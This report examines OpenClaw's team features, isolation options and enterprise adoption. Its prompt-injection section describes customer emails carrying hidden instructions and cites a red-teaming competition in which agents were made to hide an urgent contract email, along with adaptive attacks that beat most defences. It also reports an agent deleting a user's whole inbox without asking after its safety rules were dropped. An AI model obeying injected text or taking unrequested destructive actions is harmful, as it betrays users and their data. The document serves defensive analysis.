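### A leak without an attacker

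Jin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how people who trust each other can still have a privacy problem.

Suppose a research lab shares one OpenClaw assistant, and a student asks it to remember that they will be away on Friday afternoon for a medical appointment. Later, another student asks who is free on Friday. If the assistant uses the first student's message to answer, it may reveal the appointment. This can happen when the assistant is trying to give a complete answer to a reasonable question, without anyone tricking it or breaking into anything.

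The assistant could get the information in several ways. If both students message it from a chat app and all direct messages go into one session, the appointment is already in the text the model receives. If they have separate sessions, the assistant could find the appointment with the session tools. It could also have saved the appointment in its memory files, which belong to the agent as a whole. In that case, restricting the session tools to `self` would probably not help, because the assistant searches its memory separately.

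A careful model would answer that the first student is unavailable and leave out the reason. But the model would have to work out that the reason is private, because the first student never said so. People often make this judgement knowing who the others are and how they get on, while the assistant may have only a sentence about Friday.

An instruction to keep medical matters private would help, but the assistant can lose instructions. Jin and colleagues describe a case in which OpenClaw shortened a long conversation and dropped the user's safety rules from the text given to the model. The agent then deleted the user's entire email inbox without asking. A privacy rule stored in the same place could disappear in the same way.

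The example is a serious problem for the makers' argument, because mutual trust doesn't prevent the leak. The students may trust each other not to steal data or damage files but still not want to share their medical appointments. A company has the same problem when the people it trusts with its code have no reason to know a colleague's pay.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection extends the problem from people who can message the agent to anyone who can put text where the agent will read it. A customer could email the shop instructions for the agent, perhaps hidden from human readers. When Ben asks the agent to summarise the day's complaints, the model receives his request and the customer's instructions together, and it may follow both.

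A shared agent is an attractive target because it reads material from many people and can use everything the team has connected to it. OpenClaw is designed to read untrusted material, reach sensitive systems and change things outside itself. Jin and colleagues refer to the "Rule of Two", a guideline that an agent should have no more than two of these abilities.

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a competition with 272,000 attacks in 41 scenarios. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues described it in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The researchers invited the public to attack 13 models through emails, web pages, code and other material an agent might read. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about an urgent contract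 deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. These are the results that OpenClaw quotes:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

All 13 models failed at least sometimes, but their failure rates differed widely, which supports OpenClaw's advice to choose a resistant model. OpenClaw also says that resistance increases with capability within a model family, and the results for the three Claude models suggest the same. Across all the models, however, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance, so a company can't assume that the most capable model is the safest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was both capable and easy to attack.

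The competition doesn't show how often real attacks succeed. Participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to cause, while a dishonest customer would have to guess much of this. The researchers therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But they gave attackers only one turn and counted only attacks that stayed hidden, so the figures leave out attacks that build up over several turns and harmful actions that the user noticed.

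Low percentages can also be misleading when an attacker keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts aren't independent, and someone at the shop might notice 200 strange emails. But sending them takes very little effort, and in the competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts.

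The models in the study are also from an older generation (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5), and most ran with extended reasoning turned off. By September, OpenClaw users could choose GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which may resist attacks better. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to a company choosing a model in December 2026.

OpenClaw also warns that attackers who adapt to a defence have succeeded more than 80% of the time against the best defences, but it doesn't name the study behind that figure. Jin and colleagues cite a similar result from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 recently proposed defences they tested. This means that a defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks and still fail when someone studies it and looks for a way through. It doesn't mean that 90% of malicious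 emails will work on an OpenClaw agent.

There is less evidence on OpenClaw itself. Jin and colleagues cite an audit by Chen and colleagues in which a version from before 2.0 passed 57% of the prompt-injection tests. The audit had only 34 cases in six categories, so this figure comes from a handful of tests. OpenClaw also failed every case in which the user's instructions were ambiguous. That may matter just as much to a team, whose members will give unclear instructions far more often than they will face an attack.

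OpenClaw recommends giving untrusted material to a separate agent that can read but has few or no tools, and having it pass a summary to the main agent. Since v2026.9.2, the administrator also has to check which agents the reader can contact, because the default lets it contact all of them. Jin and colleagues cite a study by Lupinacci and colleagues in which all 18 models tested carried out harmful requests from other agents that they would have refused from people, so the reader agent's summaries may not be safe.

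### Past flaws and exposed installations

OpenClaw has also had ordinary software vulnerabilities, in which a control didn't work as its makers intended. Several affected the separation between users or sessions:

| Effect | What OpenClaw changed |
|---|---|
| Session tools could expose one user's transcripts to another | v2026.2.15 added a limit on their reach |
| A status tool ignored that limit | By September, the tool was limited to sessions the agent was allowed to see |
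| An agent could mistake a message from another session for a direct instruction from its user | OpenClaw now labels such messages as coming from another session |
| People with restricted roles could read a colleague's draft if they knew its key | v2026.9.2 checks their access |

OSV's *CVE-2026-41350* (2026), published in April, describes the status tool's flaw. Two months earlier, OpenClaw had introduced the limit that the tool ignored.

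GitLab's list of software advisories describes the mistaken messages and two other flaws that let the wrong people give orders. In one, OpenClaw recognised approved Telegram users by their usernames, which people can change and others can reuse. In the other, if the administrator had opened direct messages on Slack to everyone, anyone who could message the agent that way could use privileged commands.

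Flaws like these are common in young software, and publishing them helps users. They are also a practical reason for teams to take the makers' warning seriously, because even if Eva sets every limit correctly, an undiscovered bug may cause one to fail.

Many people also make their Gateways reachable by strangers. The United Nations University (UNU) reported in spring 2026 that 135,000 OpenClaw installations had been found exposed to the internet early in the year. Its article also mentions a critical flaw that let outsiders run code and another that could give them control of an agent. The 135,000 figure is for installations that outsiders could reach, and it doesn't show how many of them lacked a password or were broken into. It also predates version 2.0, but cloud workers need a Gateway they can reach from outside, which gives companies a new reason to make theirs reachable.

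Add-on skills are another risk for a shared agent, because one colleague can install a skill that affects everybody. According to UNU, 12% of the skills in OpenClaw's public marketplace contained malicious code. Jin and colleagues report 335 malicious skills out of more than 5,700, or about 6%. The sources may have counted at different times or in different ways, but either share is high for software that people install on an agent with access to their email.

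### Is a documented limit enough?

UNU argues that OpenClaw's design is right for a personal assistant on one's own machine but becomes "a security failure at organizational scale". It says that in a shared deployment, one user's conversations, files and API keys become visible to another. That describes the old default for direct messages, but it slightly overstates the exposure, because a shared conversation reveals an API key only if the key appears in the conversation or the agent can find it elsewhere. Still, UNU's main objection has become more relevant since the article came out, because version 2.0 invites teams to share one agent.

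The makers reply that they never offered this kind of separation. They list "one shared gateway/agent used by mutually untrusted or adversarial users" as unsupported, and they close security reports that assume hostile users on one Gateway, or that show prompt injection without any bypass of a permission, sign-in check or sandbox. This policy follows from their argument that administrators should expect someone to manipulate the model, though it can sound like a way to avoid responsibility. By that reasoning, a report of manipulation isn't a new discovery unless it also shows a failure elsewhere, such as a broken sandbox.

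The reply is fair for a team like OpenClaw's own, whose members work on the same public code and want to know what everyone is doing. For them, broad access is much of the benefit. Jin and colleagues cite research by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who found that defences against harmful messages spreading between agents also hindered legitimate cooperation.

It is less convincing for most companies, where trust depends on the subject. Ana may trust Ben to change the checkout page but not to read her messages about a medical appointment. The names of the sharing settings could also mislead her, because "Draft" and "Read-only" look like the access controls in a document editor and she is unlikely to read a security page before using them.

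Changing the default in an upgrade made this worse. A limit that users have to learn from documentation should stay the same, or at least change only with an administrator's agreement. OpenClaw explained the change openly, but it could have kept the old default for existing installations and applied the new one only to fresh installations.

Until a company has separated its agents, the safest rule is to connect a shared agent only to what everyone who can message it is allowed to use, and to tell it only what they are all allowed to know.

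## How can a company keep people who do not trust each other apart?

OpenClaw separates groups that don't trust each other by giving each one its own complete Gateway, with its own agents, accounts and files. People on different Gateways can't open each other's sessions, so every split removes some of the collaboration that version 2.0 made possible.

### What each group needs for itself

In OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting*, a guide from July 2026, each group, or tenant, has a separate Gateway and shares none of the following:

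| What to separate | What it includes | What could happen if two tenants shared it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Settings, transcripts, memory | One tenant's agent could find the other's conversations |
| Workspace | The files an agent works on | One agent could read the other's files or change them |
| Credentials | Model keys, chat accounts, the Gateway's token | One tenant could act through the other's accounts |
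| Network | Connections between the Gateways | One agent could contact the other's Gateway directly |

If tenants might attack each other, OpenClaw also recommends giving each one a separate operating-system account or, better, a separate computer. When two Gateways share an account, an agent that runs commands for one tenant can probably open the other tenant's files without going through the other Gateway.

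The Gateways need different accounts on outside services too, or the web shop's engineers could still reach finance's email through a shared mailbox.

### One container per tenant

The `openclaw fleet` command creates and manages these separate Gateways. It puts each one in a container with its own files and network. OpenClaw calls the container and its Gateway a cell.

Suppose Eva wants a cell for the finance department. According to OpenClaw's *Fleet*, a reference page from July, she types `openclaw fleet create finance`. The command sets up separate folders and a private network, starts the container and waits up to about a minute for the Gateway to respond. It prints the new Gateway's token only once, so Eva has to save it. She then connects finance's own model account and chat accounts inside the cell.

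By default, each cell can use up to 2 GB of memory, two processors and 512 processes, which keeps one runaway agent from using all of the host computer's resources. Twenty cells could use up to 40 GB of memory. At first, only programs on the host can reach a cell, so Eva has to add a proxy or a private network before finance can use it from their desks.

When fleet upgrades a Gateway, it restores the old container if the new version doesn't respond within about a minute. That should help companies that remember the failed updates of July.

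Eva also remains responsible for other work. Each cell needs its own chat accounts, so one Slack bot can't serve both finance and engineering. Departments can't create their own cells or see what those cells cost. Eva has to stop a cell before backing it up, and she has to guard the backup file like a password because it contains the tenant's secrets.

Eva should also check outgoing connections. Cells can't contact each other directly, but by default they can connect to anything else, probably including the company's internal servers. Fleet works with two container programs, Docker and Podman. With Podman, Eva can block all outgoing connections, but this also cuts the agent off from cloud models and chat apps. With Docker, she has to write firewall rules herself. Red Hat (2026) limits outgoing connections without blocking them all. In its OpenClaw setup, the agent's container can reach only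 a proxy and the service that looks up internet addresses, and the proxy makes all other connections for it.

Fleet was experimental in July, so its commands and container settings could change without warning. OpenClaw still called it "currently experimental" on 9 September, ten days after version 2.0. A company that depends on fleet should test each upgrade on a spare cell first.

### The isolation ladder

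OpenClaw's guide recommends stronger separation for tenants who pose a higher risk:

| Separation | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet's standard container | Accidents, and a hijacked agent that can't break out | Memory for a full Gateway per tenant |
| gVisor, a layer between the container and the host's kernel | Many attacks that use a flaw in the kernel | Slower file and network access, and some programs may not work |
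| Kata Containers or other micro-VMs, which give each cell its own kernel | An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a cell | More memory, and a host that can run virtual machines |
| Separate machines with separate administrators | Hostile tenants, and an administrator whom a tenant doesn't trust | More machines and more staff time |

Ordinary containers on the same computer share a kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic warns in its advice on deploying agents that a kernel flaw could let a program escape its container. It considers this risk acceptable for some users and recommends gVisor or a separate virtual machine for the rest.

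An escape could be especially serious with fleet, because all the cells one administrator creates normally run under the same user ID on the host. A program that broke out of one cell could read the other tenants' files, unless another control on the host stopped it. Fleet has no option to turn on gVisor or Kata, so Eva would have to configure them in Docker or Podman.

Neither protects tenants from Eva. Whoever administers the host can read the cells' files, see their tokens and enter the containers. Moving finance to a second machine doesn't change this if Eva administers that one too.

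Stronger separation around a Gateway also doesn't protect the people who share it from each other.

### Separate workspaces for hundreds of people

In spring 2026, the United Nations University (UNU) offered OpenClaw to hundreds of people without changing the software's code. UNU's *Multi-User OpenClaw* describes the platform built around it. A user signs in with a Google, Microsoft, GitHub or work account, and the platform creates a workspace in about a minute. It writes a configuration file for that user, which OpenClaw reads just as it would on a laptop. UNU adopts a new release by changing one version number, whereas an organisation that had modified the code would have to merge its changes each time.

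Every user has separate computing resources, storage and secrets. The container's system files are read-only, and outgoing connections can reach only approved services. If someone changes a workspace's security settings, the platform detects and reverses the change.

To save money, UNU shuts down a workspace after 30 minutes without activity and restarts it when the user returns or three minutes before a scheduled job. UNU reports 300–400 registered users on five to seven servers for less than $450 a month, or at most about $1.50 per person. Most users were idle at any given time, so a company whose staff use their agents all day would pay more. The figure probably leaves out much of the cost of the models, because UNU ran its own and let users add keys for others.

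UNU runs 93 automated tests to check that users' data stays separate. The tests are useful after an upgrade, but they can only catch failures that somebody thought to test for. UNU doesn't mention an outside security review. UNU considers the standard setup suitable for employees on trusted infrastructure and recommends stronger isolation for strangers on the public internet.

Users can also weaken the separation themselves. In one of UNU's examples, a colleague mentions a user's agent in Slack and asks about yesterday's report. The agent keeps the two people's chat histories separate but works with the same files for both. Once users connect their agents to a Slack channel, their colleagues may be able to access their files by asking the agents.

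A much smaller installation can do without such a platform. *Why I build a multi-user OpenClaw Gateway* describes how liyouqi, after his tenant IDs failed, gave each member of his family a separate container, folder and token on one computer. He found that building a management system would take too much work, and he recommends his setup for 5 to 20 people. When one container failed, the others kept running, but his sample configuration puts them all on one network, so they could still contact each other. Fleet avoids this by giving each cell its own network.

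### Separation across many machines

Fleet manages cells on a single host. In July, OpenClaw left larger installations to "a dedicated control-plane layer", meaning software that creates and supervises Gateways across many machines.

The foundation announced a project for this purpose on 29 September. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, describes a free platform that supports multiple tenants and has "hard security boundaries". The platform runs on Kubernetes, which manages containers across machines, and lets a company substitute its own sandbox. According to Goodtech's *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026), it strictly separates workspaces so that data can't leak between teams or departments.

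This could eventually replace much of what UNU had to build. But at the announcement, Lin considered the platform ready only for internal pilots, with version 1.0 due later in 2026. The foundation also had not yet published a design showing how the protections work together, so payroll would be a poor first pilot.

### NanoClaw's approach

NanoClaw is another open-source agent that people use through chat apps. NanoClaw's *Security model*, in a copy from August 2026, assumes that prompt injection will eventually succeed and that the agent will then act as if the attacker had written its instructions. The developers therefore try to leave a hijacked agent with "nothing to steal and nowhere to go".

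NanoClaw runs every active session in its own container. According to the project, the agent has no administrator rights there and sees only the folders someone has shared with it. This is a safer starting point than OpenClaw's default of no sandbox. But NanoClaw's developers expect a hijacked agent to endanger one "agent group", so sessions in the same group presumably still share some data.

Fleet separates more of the software than NanoClaw does. According to Docker, the company behind the container program, NanoClaw has one layer that handles scheduled tasks and memory and passes each message to the right agent. A bug in that layer could affect several groups at once. In a fleet, each tenant has a complete Gateway, so the same kind of bug would be less likely to send finance's messages to the coding agent.

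Like fleet, NanoClaw has a weakness with outgoing connections because it allows them by default. An optional setting blocks the agent from reaching the internet except through a gateway that manages credentials.

It is less clear how strong NanoClaw's containers are. NanoClaw's hardening guide rules out micro-VMs, but Docker announced that NanoClaw could run in Docker Sandboxes, which use them. The guide may cover only the standard installation. A company should check which version it would get because, according to Docker, a micro-VM would still contain an agent that escaped its container.

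### Dividing up the web shop

Suppose the web shop has grown. Ana, Ben and Chen's team builds the website, and a second engineering team writes the warehouse software. A finance department handles salaries and bank accounts. Farah is back as an outside contractor to test refunds.

For any two groups, Eva can ask whether it would be acceptable for everyone in one group to read every transcript and use every account belonging to the other's agents. This leads to three Gateways:

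| Group | Gateway | What the split costs |
|---|---|---|
| Both engineering teams | One shared Gateway | Nothing, because they stay together |
| Finance | Its own, on a separate machine | Engineers can't join finance's sessions, and the agents can't search each other's |
| Farah | Her own, on a small rented server | She can't read the engineers' sessions or take them over |

The engineers can share a Gateway because they already work on each other's code and because a change to postage on the website may affect the warehouse. Each team can have its own agent, and the agents can still detect overlapping work. Eva should connect the customer support mailbox only if both teams may read it. If the warehouse team later needs an agent to handle staff sick leave, that agent should have its own Gateway.

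Finance fails the test because engineers have no reason to see salaries. A cell on the engineers' host would prevent most accidents, but Eva and any attacker who took over the host could read everything in it. If even Eva shouldn't see salaries, someone else has to administer finance's machine.

Eva should be especially careful about running an ordinary Gateway beside the cells. Fleet keeps the tenants' folders under the account of the person who runs it. If her own agent ran commands on the host under that account, it could probably read every tenant's files, and one malicious email to the agent might be enough to expose them.

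The split is a nuisance when a problem concerns both departments. Suppose the bookkeeper notices that some customers got their refund twice. She can't bring Chen into her session, so she has to do the "meat proxy" work that shared sessions were supposed to end. She copies the relevant details into a message, leaves out the bank data and passes his questions to her agent.

Eva can avoid some of it by also giving the bookkeeper a sign-in on the engineers' Gateway. The bookkeeper could then join Chen's session about refunds and question the coding agent herself. The engineers still may not enter finance's Gateway, and the bookkeeper must not paste salaries or bank details into Chen's session.

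Farah's case is less clear. If Eva only wants to prevent mistakes, a guest role with a required sandbox may be enough. But Farah also works for other companies, and the shop can't check how well she protects her laptop. With her own Gateway, she gets test data, a separate model key and a GitHub account that can only propose changes. Eva limits outgoing connections to the services Farah needs. Someone who steals Farah's login gets the test data but not the engineers' transcripts.

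The drawback is that Farah's agent starts without anything the engineers' agent has learned about refunds, so Ana has to write a summary. Ana could also sign in to Farah's Gateway and work with her in a shared session. If she does, she should assume Farah may keep everything she types, and she shouldn't connect her personal model account, because Farah's agent might be able to reach the stored credentials.

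When the contract ends, Eva can delete the rented server. If she set up Farah's Gateway with fleet, the ordinary removal command deletes the container but keeps the data unless she adds an option to erase it too. She also has to cancel the GitHub account and the model key, because both keep working after the Gateway is gone.

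## How far has OpenClaw become a tool for companies?

By late 2026, OpenClaw suited small teams that had someone to run the server and whose members trusted each other. Few larger companies appear to have gone beyond trials. A month after version 2.0, OpenClaw's makers admitted that most IT departments still banned software like it, and they announced a separate platform to change that.

### Why companies restricted it

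WIRED reported in February 2026 that technology companies were restricting OpenClaw. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes the report. Jason Grad, who runs the startup Massive, warned his 20 employees on Slack that the software was "unvetted and high-risk" and told them to keep it off company hardware and away from work accounts. An executive at Meta told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs.

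The executive described a rule for his own team. It covered regular work laptops, so he may have accepted tests on other machines. Some later summaries reported the rule as a ban by Meta as a whole, including the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's database of AI incidents.

The widest restrictions came from China. In March, authorities there moved to stop state-owned companies, government agencies and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers, although some local governments were trying to build an industry around it.

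These organisations had similar worries. Fortune (2026) listed leaked data, unintended commands and attackers who quietly take over the agent. Ben Seri, co-founder of the security company Zafran, told the magazine that OpenClaw's "only rule is that it has no rules". That freedom attracted hobbyists, but it also let employees connect the company mailbox to an agent without asking anyone.

Careless installations and accidents gave people concrete reasons to worry. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* reports that scans in January found tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations that outsiders could reach, and hundreds of thousands two months later. It also reports that OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab.

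Microsoft changed its attitude most visibly. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February. By May the company was testing an OpenClaw-based program internally, and by July it had announced Microsoft Scout, a set of always-on agents that use OpenClaw's technology. OpenClaw quotes Nadella describing such agents as "enterprise grade Claws". Microsoft added its own security and controls, so it doesn't necessarily consider an ordinary OpenClaw installation safe for offices.

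It isn't clear whether Grad or the Meta executive has relaxed his rule. Most companies probably still banned OpenClaw at the end of September, when Lin wrote in the announcement of OpenClaw Enterprise that most organisations banned such platforms "altogether" by default. He gave no numbers, and he had a reason to stress the problem because he was introducing a remedy. But it is also an awkward admission from a project that wants companies to use its software. The Slovenian magazine Monitor, in *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka* (2026), also reported that IT departments had banned OpenClaw en masse, and described the new platform as an attempt to rescue its reputation.

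### Does version 2.0 aim at businesses?

VentureBeat interpreted version 2.0 as a bet that companies want one platform to be both "runtime and workplace", where agents run and people assign, watch and take over their work. A company could then provide agents to its staff as a shared service instead of leaving each developer to run one on a laptop. The Czech journalist Fikar, in *OpenClaw 2.0 míří do firem*, also concluded from the team features that the release was aimed at companies.

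Hannes Rudolph's release post gives a different impression. His first example is a parent whose agent watches for emails from school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. He writes that OpenClaw can become multiplayer "with your family or team", and adds, "We are not selling anything here". SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) also presents OpenClaw as a personal "digital secretary" and the changes as mostly quality-of-life improvements.

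The documentation is closer to VentureBeat's view. By October, the menu in OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) listed a group of pages under the heading "Why OpenClaw", covering the trust boundary, rules written as code, identity and roles, secrets, safe upgrades and the origin of the software. A company's security department asks about these things, but someone using a personal assistant at home probably doesn't. However, the page on identity in OpenClaw's September version limits the offer to "people who already trust each other".

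Version 2.0 is therefore designed more for teams than for companies. OpenClaw's developers were already planning a separate design for larger organisations. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Is Going Enterprise (RFC 27) + Redis Agent File System* (2026), a machine-written summary from two days before the release, describes a system for thousands of users in which each team or customer has its own Gateway.

The release still removed some practical obstacles for companies. *刚刚，OpenClaw 2.0来了，龙虾升级*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, points to the move to a database, the 30-day history of approval requests and the blunt warning about downgrades. It argues that developers work on such things when they want to turn a demonstration into a production tool. This is persuasive, because a hobbyist can tolerate a lost conversation more easily than a business can.

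VentureBeat also asked whether OpenClaw had solved the isolation problems that led people to build alternatives such as NanoClaw, and answered "increasingly yes at the capability level — but not necessarily by default". Defaults matter a lot in a company because an employee who installs OpenClaw without telling anyone is unlikely to configure roles and sandboxes first.

### What a buyer would get

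Companies that buy software usually have requirements beyond its features. The table compares the common ones with what the OpenClaw project supplies and what a company can get elsewhere.

| Requirement | From the project | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Works with outside identity services | Companies sell those services |
| Roles | Included, but off until someone configures them | Some platforms add limits on model use |
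| Audit | Activity records, but no complete legal archive | A separate logging system can keep copies |
| Isolation | Separate Gateways, plus a platform for pilots | Several companies offer stronger sandboxes |
| Support | Documentation and community help | Some hosts sell it |
| Contract | An open-source licence without a warranty | A host can offer one for its own service |
| Compliance | Some useful controls and records | Vendors can help, but the company stays responsible |
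| Predictable cost | Free software and some spending information | Fixed plans, quotas and rate limits |

The project does best on sign-in and roles. In version 2.0, a browser user with limited access can request administrator rights for a temporary need, and an administrator has to approve the request. VentureBeat considered this one of the more important additions for large deployments. At the web shop, Chen could ask Eva for the rights he needs to repair a setting instead of borrowing her login.

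Support is harder. If the shop's Gateway stops working on the Friday before Christmas, Eva can search the documentation or ask other users, but nobody has promised to answer by Saturday. The foundation started with six engineers, too few to be on call for every web shop.

The software's licence provides no warranty, so the shop would have little hope of recovering its losses from the project if an update destroyed its orders. A host could accept some responsibility in a contract, but the shop would need to check whether that covers the agent's mistakes or only failures of the host's servers.

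Compliance depends on how the company uses the software. Suppose a customer asks the shop to erase their personal data. Their address may be in a transcript, the agent's memory, a checkpoint of changed files and last month's backup. The shop can search all of these because it runs the Gateway itself. But the model's provider has also received the address, so Eva has to find out how long it keeps such data, even if she buys a better sandbox.

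OpenClaw is free, but its running costs are difficult to predict because the shop pays for model use, cloud workers and Eva's time. According to VentureBeat, the Control UI can show account balances, budgets and spending, but only if the model provider makes this information available. Eva can see how much is left in an account today, but she can't tell from the balance what next month's tasks will cost.

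A hosting plan can make part of the bill more predictable. Codiac, for example, advertised hosted OpenClaw with a free tier of one agent and 100 messages a day, and a $49-a-month tier with five agents, 10,000 messages a day and priority support. Single sign-on, which lets staff use their company login, came only with the enterprise tier, which had a negotiated price. Codiac has since marked the page as archived, so the offer may have ended. The price of such plans may not include calls to the model, which could easily cost more than $49.

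### Companies that sell the missing parts

Other companies have built products around OpenClaw. Some run it for customers, while others sell the controls that security departments want before they allow its use.

Best Practice AI's *what is open claw?* collects headlines about two such companies from early in the year. Kilo offered KiloClaw, which let anyone start a hosted agent in 60 seconds. Its waiting list reached 3,500 sign-ups in two weeks. Runlayer offered secured OpenClaw agents to large companies.

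With a hosted agent, Eva doesn't have to maintain a server, but she loses part of what made OpenClaw attractive. The foundation promotes personal AI that "runs on your machine". Another company may now hold the shop's transcripts and passwords, so the shop has to trust that company as well as the model provider.

The chipmaker Nvidia offers NemoClaw, a package that installs OpenClaw with Nvidia's open models and a protective runtime called OpenShell. The package is meant to let people run an agent privately on their own hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that every company "needs to have an OpenClaw strategy". Nvidia sells hardware for running models, so he would benefit if companies followed this advice.

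OpenShell puts the agent in a sandbox whose limits the agent doesn't control. "An agent shouldn't enforce its own boundaries," Nvidia's John Fanelli says in Gillin (2026), *Red Hat and Nvidia expand their partnership to secure autonomous AI agents*. Red Hat is working to build OpenShell into its AI platforms. The two companies also offer monitoring that runs on a separate processor, so it can keep working even if an attacker takes over the main computer. Red Hat says it can quarantine a hijacked agent in milliseconds.

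Gillin writes about agents in general, but a week later Hof (2026) reported in *Red Hat introduces sandbox for OpenClaw agents* that Red Hat's staff have also presented OpenShell as a way to govern OpenClaw. OpenShell would help if a malicious email told the shop's agent to upload its files to an unknown server, because the sandbox could block the connection. It would help less if Ben asked the agent about Chen's salary, because the agent may have permission both to read the payroll folder and to answer him.

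Red Hat and Nvidia's design also includes rate limits, quotas and a way to attribute model costs to people or departments. Eva could use these to stop one team from spending the company's whole budget. The design suits organisations that already run large computing platforms, but would be far too much for a shop with eight employees.

In November, Nvidia gave OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source infrastructure software. Barkley (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that the organisations that build OpenShell into their products will govern it there. This makes OpenShell less risky for Nvidia's competitors to depend on. The project joined at the "Sandbox" level, the foundation's label for early-stage projects, which is unrelated to how well OpenShell contains an agent.

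Smaller vendors have added more layers. Computer Weekly's *Finding NemoClaw, Solo fishes out production agentic runtime for Kubernetes* reports that the infrastructure company Solo supports NemoClaw in kagent, its platform for running agents. Kagent adds identity, policy enforcement and monitoring. A company could assemble most of what it needs from these products, but it would depend on several young projects and need staff who understand how they fit together.

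### Who pays for the foundation

A buyer also needs some confidence that OpenClaw will still have maintainers in a few years. The project's early funding wasn't sustainable. When Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, Fortune reported that he said he was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server. According to his personal site, steipete, OpenAI was already sponsoring the project by then.

Dave Morin now chairs the foundation, according to AI Engineer. The foundation's July announcement lists four major donors: the University of Michigan, OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company. The university, the largest donor, has also set up an Institute for Agentic Computing as an academic home for OpenClaw. Red Hat became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

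The July announcement doesn't include funding amounts, so OpenAI's share of the budget is unknown. OpenAI also has influence beyond money, because it supplies model use, has contributed security work and employs Steinberger, whose team there, Claw Labs, works on improvements to OpenClaw. OpenClaw Enterprise also began at OpenAI, which later donated it to the foundation.

This support is valuable and doesn't give OpenAI ownership of the project. But OpenAI also sells agents that compete with OpenClaw. If it moved Steinberger's team to other work, the foundation would keep the code and its own employees but lose a lot of help. The other sponsors reduce this risk, as do companies such as Tencent, which contributes full-time maintainers. A company that depends on OpenClaw should still check that it could move its sessions elsewhere or pay someone else to maintain the code.

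### Who uses it at work

The most detailed example since August comes from OpenAI employee RJ Marsan, who says in Lin's announcement that his team's agent, Androidclaw, sorts problems reported in chat channels. When someone reports a broken build, it finds the code change responsible and can fix it. When someone complained that a tab had disappeared from the app, it replied in about 30 seconds with a link to the incident. It can also publish a fix, with a video as evidence, and then merge the fix.

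This goes well beyond a demonstration, because the agent has access to real code and colleagues rely on its answers. But the account comes from one satisfied employee at OpenAI, which sponsors the foundation and helped create the platform. OpenAI also has an unusual number of people who know how to supervise an agent. The example doesn't show whether its staff use version 2.0's shared sessions, since Marsan describes an agent that people reach through chat channels.

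Red Hat is also testing OpenClaw Enterprise internally. In its July announcement, the foundation said four more companies, Siemens, Cadence, Synopsys and Dassault Systèmes, were building engineering agents on NemoClaw, and that these agents had cut weeks of chip verification and simulation to hours. That work began before 2.0, and the foundation was thanking its partners when it described it, so the account is more reliable on what the companies were trying to do than on their results.

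UNU, which is outside this circle, had hundreds of OpenClaw users before 2.0. Its experience suggests that an organisation can make OpenClaw widely available if it has engineers to build the surrounding system. But each person had a separate workspace, so it isn't evidence that many people wanted to share one agent.

The overall figures are less informative than they look:

| Figure | What it measures | Why it can mislead |
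|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million new "claws" a week in July | Newly created agents | Many may be tests or agents that people soon abandoned |
| 388,000 GitHub stars around the 2.0 release | People who bookmarked the code | They may never have installed it |
| 38th of 44 in a tracker of coding agents | Mainly visible public activity | It misses private and unlabelled work |

At 4.5 million a week, people would create 234 million claws in a year, so the foundation's figure is hard to read as a count of regular users. It also doesn't separate home use from business use.

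The tracker in Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation* has the opposite problem, since it must be missing some of the agent's work. In August it detected no public code by OpenClaw and listed no sign of business from a citable source. But OpenClaw's developers were using the agent to write OpenClaw itself, whose code is public. The tracker probably missed this work because the agent's changes appear under a person's name.

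It is easier to show that companies are interested in OpenClaw than that they use it. In *Agentic AI Enters Its Enterprise Execution Era*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester describes many discussions about OpenClaw with business clients around the world since March. But those clients may have been deciding whether to ban it. To measure use, a survey would need to cover how many employees use OpenClaw each week, for what, and with whose permission.

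Lin himself judges that the deployment of always-running agents "remains limited". He had access to the project's partners and good reason to name a large customer if he could. His statement dates from September, though, and companies often need more than a few months to approve new software. The technology site The New Stack still described the project as "wooing the enterprise" in a late November headline, reproduced in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

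### Has the moment passed?

Sceptics argue that OpenClaw turned towards companies after most of the excitement had faded. VentureBeat reports that Google searches for it peaked in March and had fallen substantially by the release. The Chinese article reports that the most common question about OpenClaw over the previous six months was whether it had lost its popularity, and that many users had already left.

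Growth in GitHub stars has slowed similarly. OpenClaw had about 247,000 on 2 March and 363,000 when UNU described its platform later in the year. By the release it had 388,000, 7% more. Techzine uses stars and website traffic to argue that adoption has levelled off, but concedes that these figures are weak evidence of how people use agents at work.

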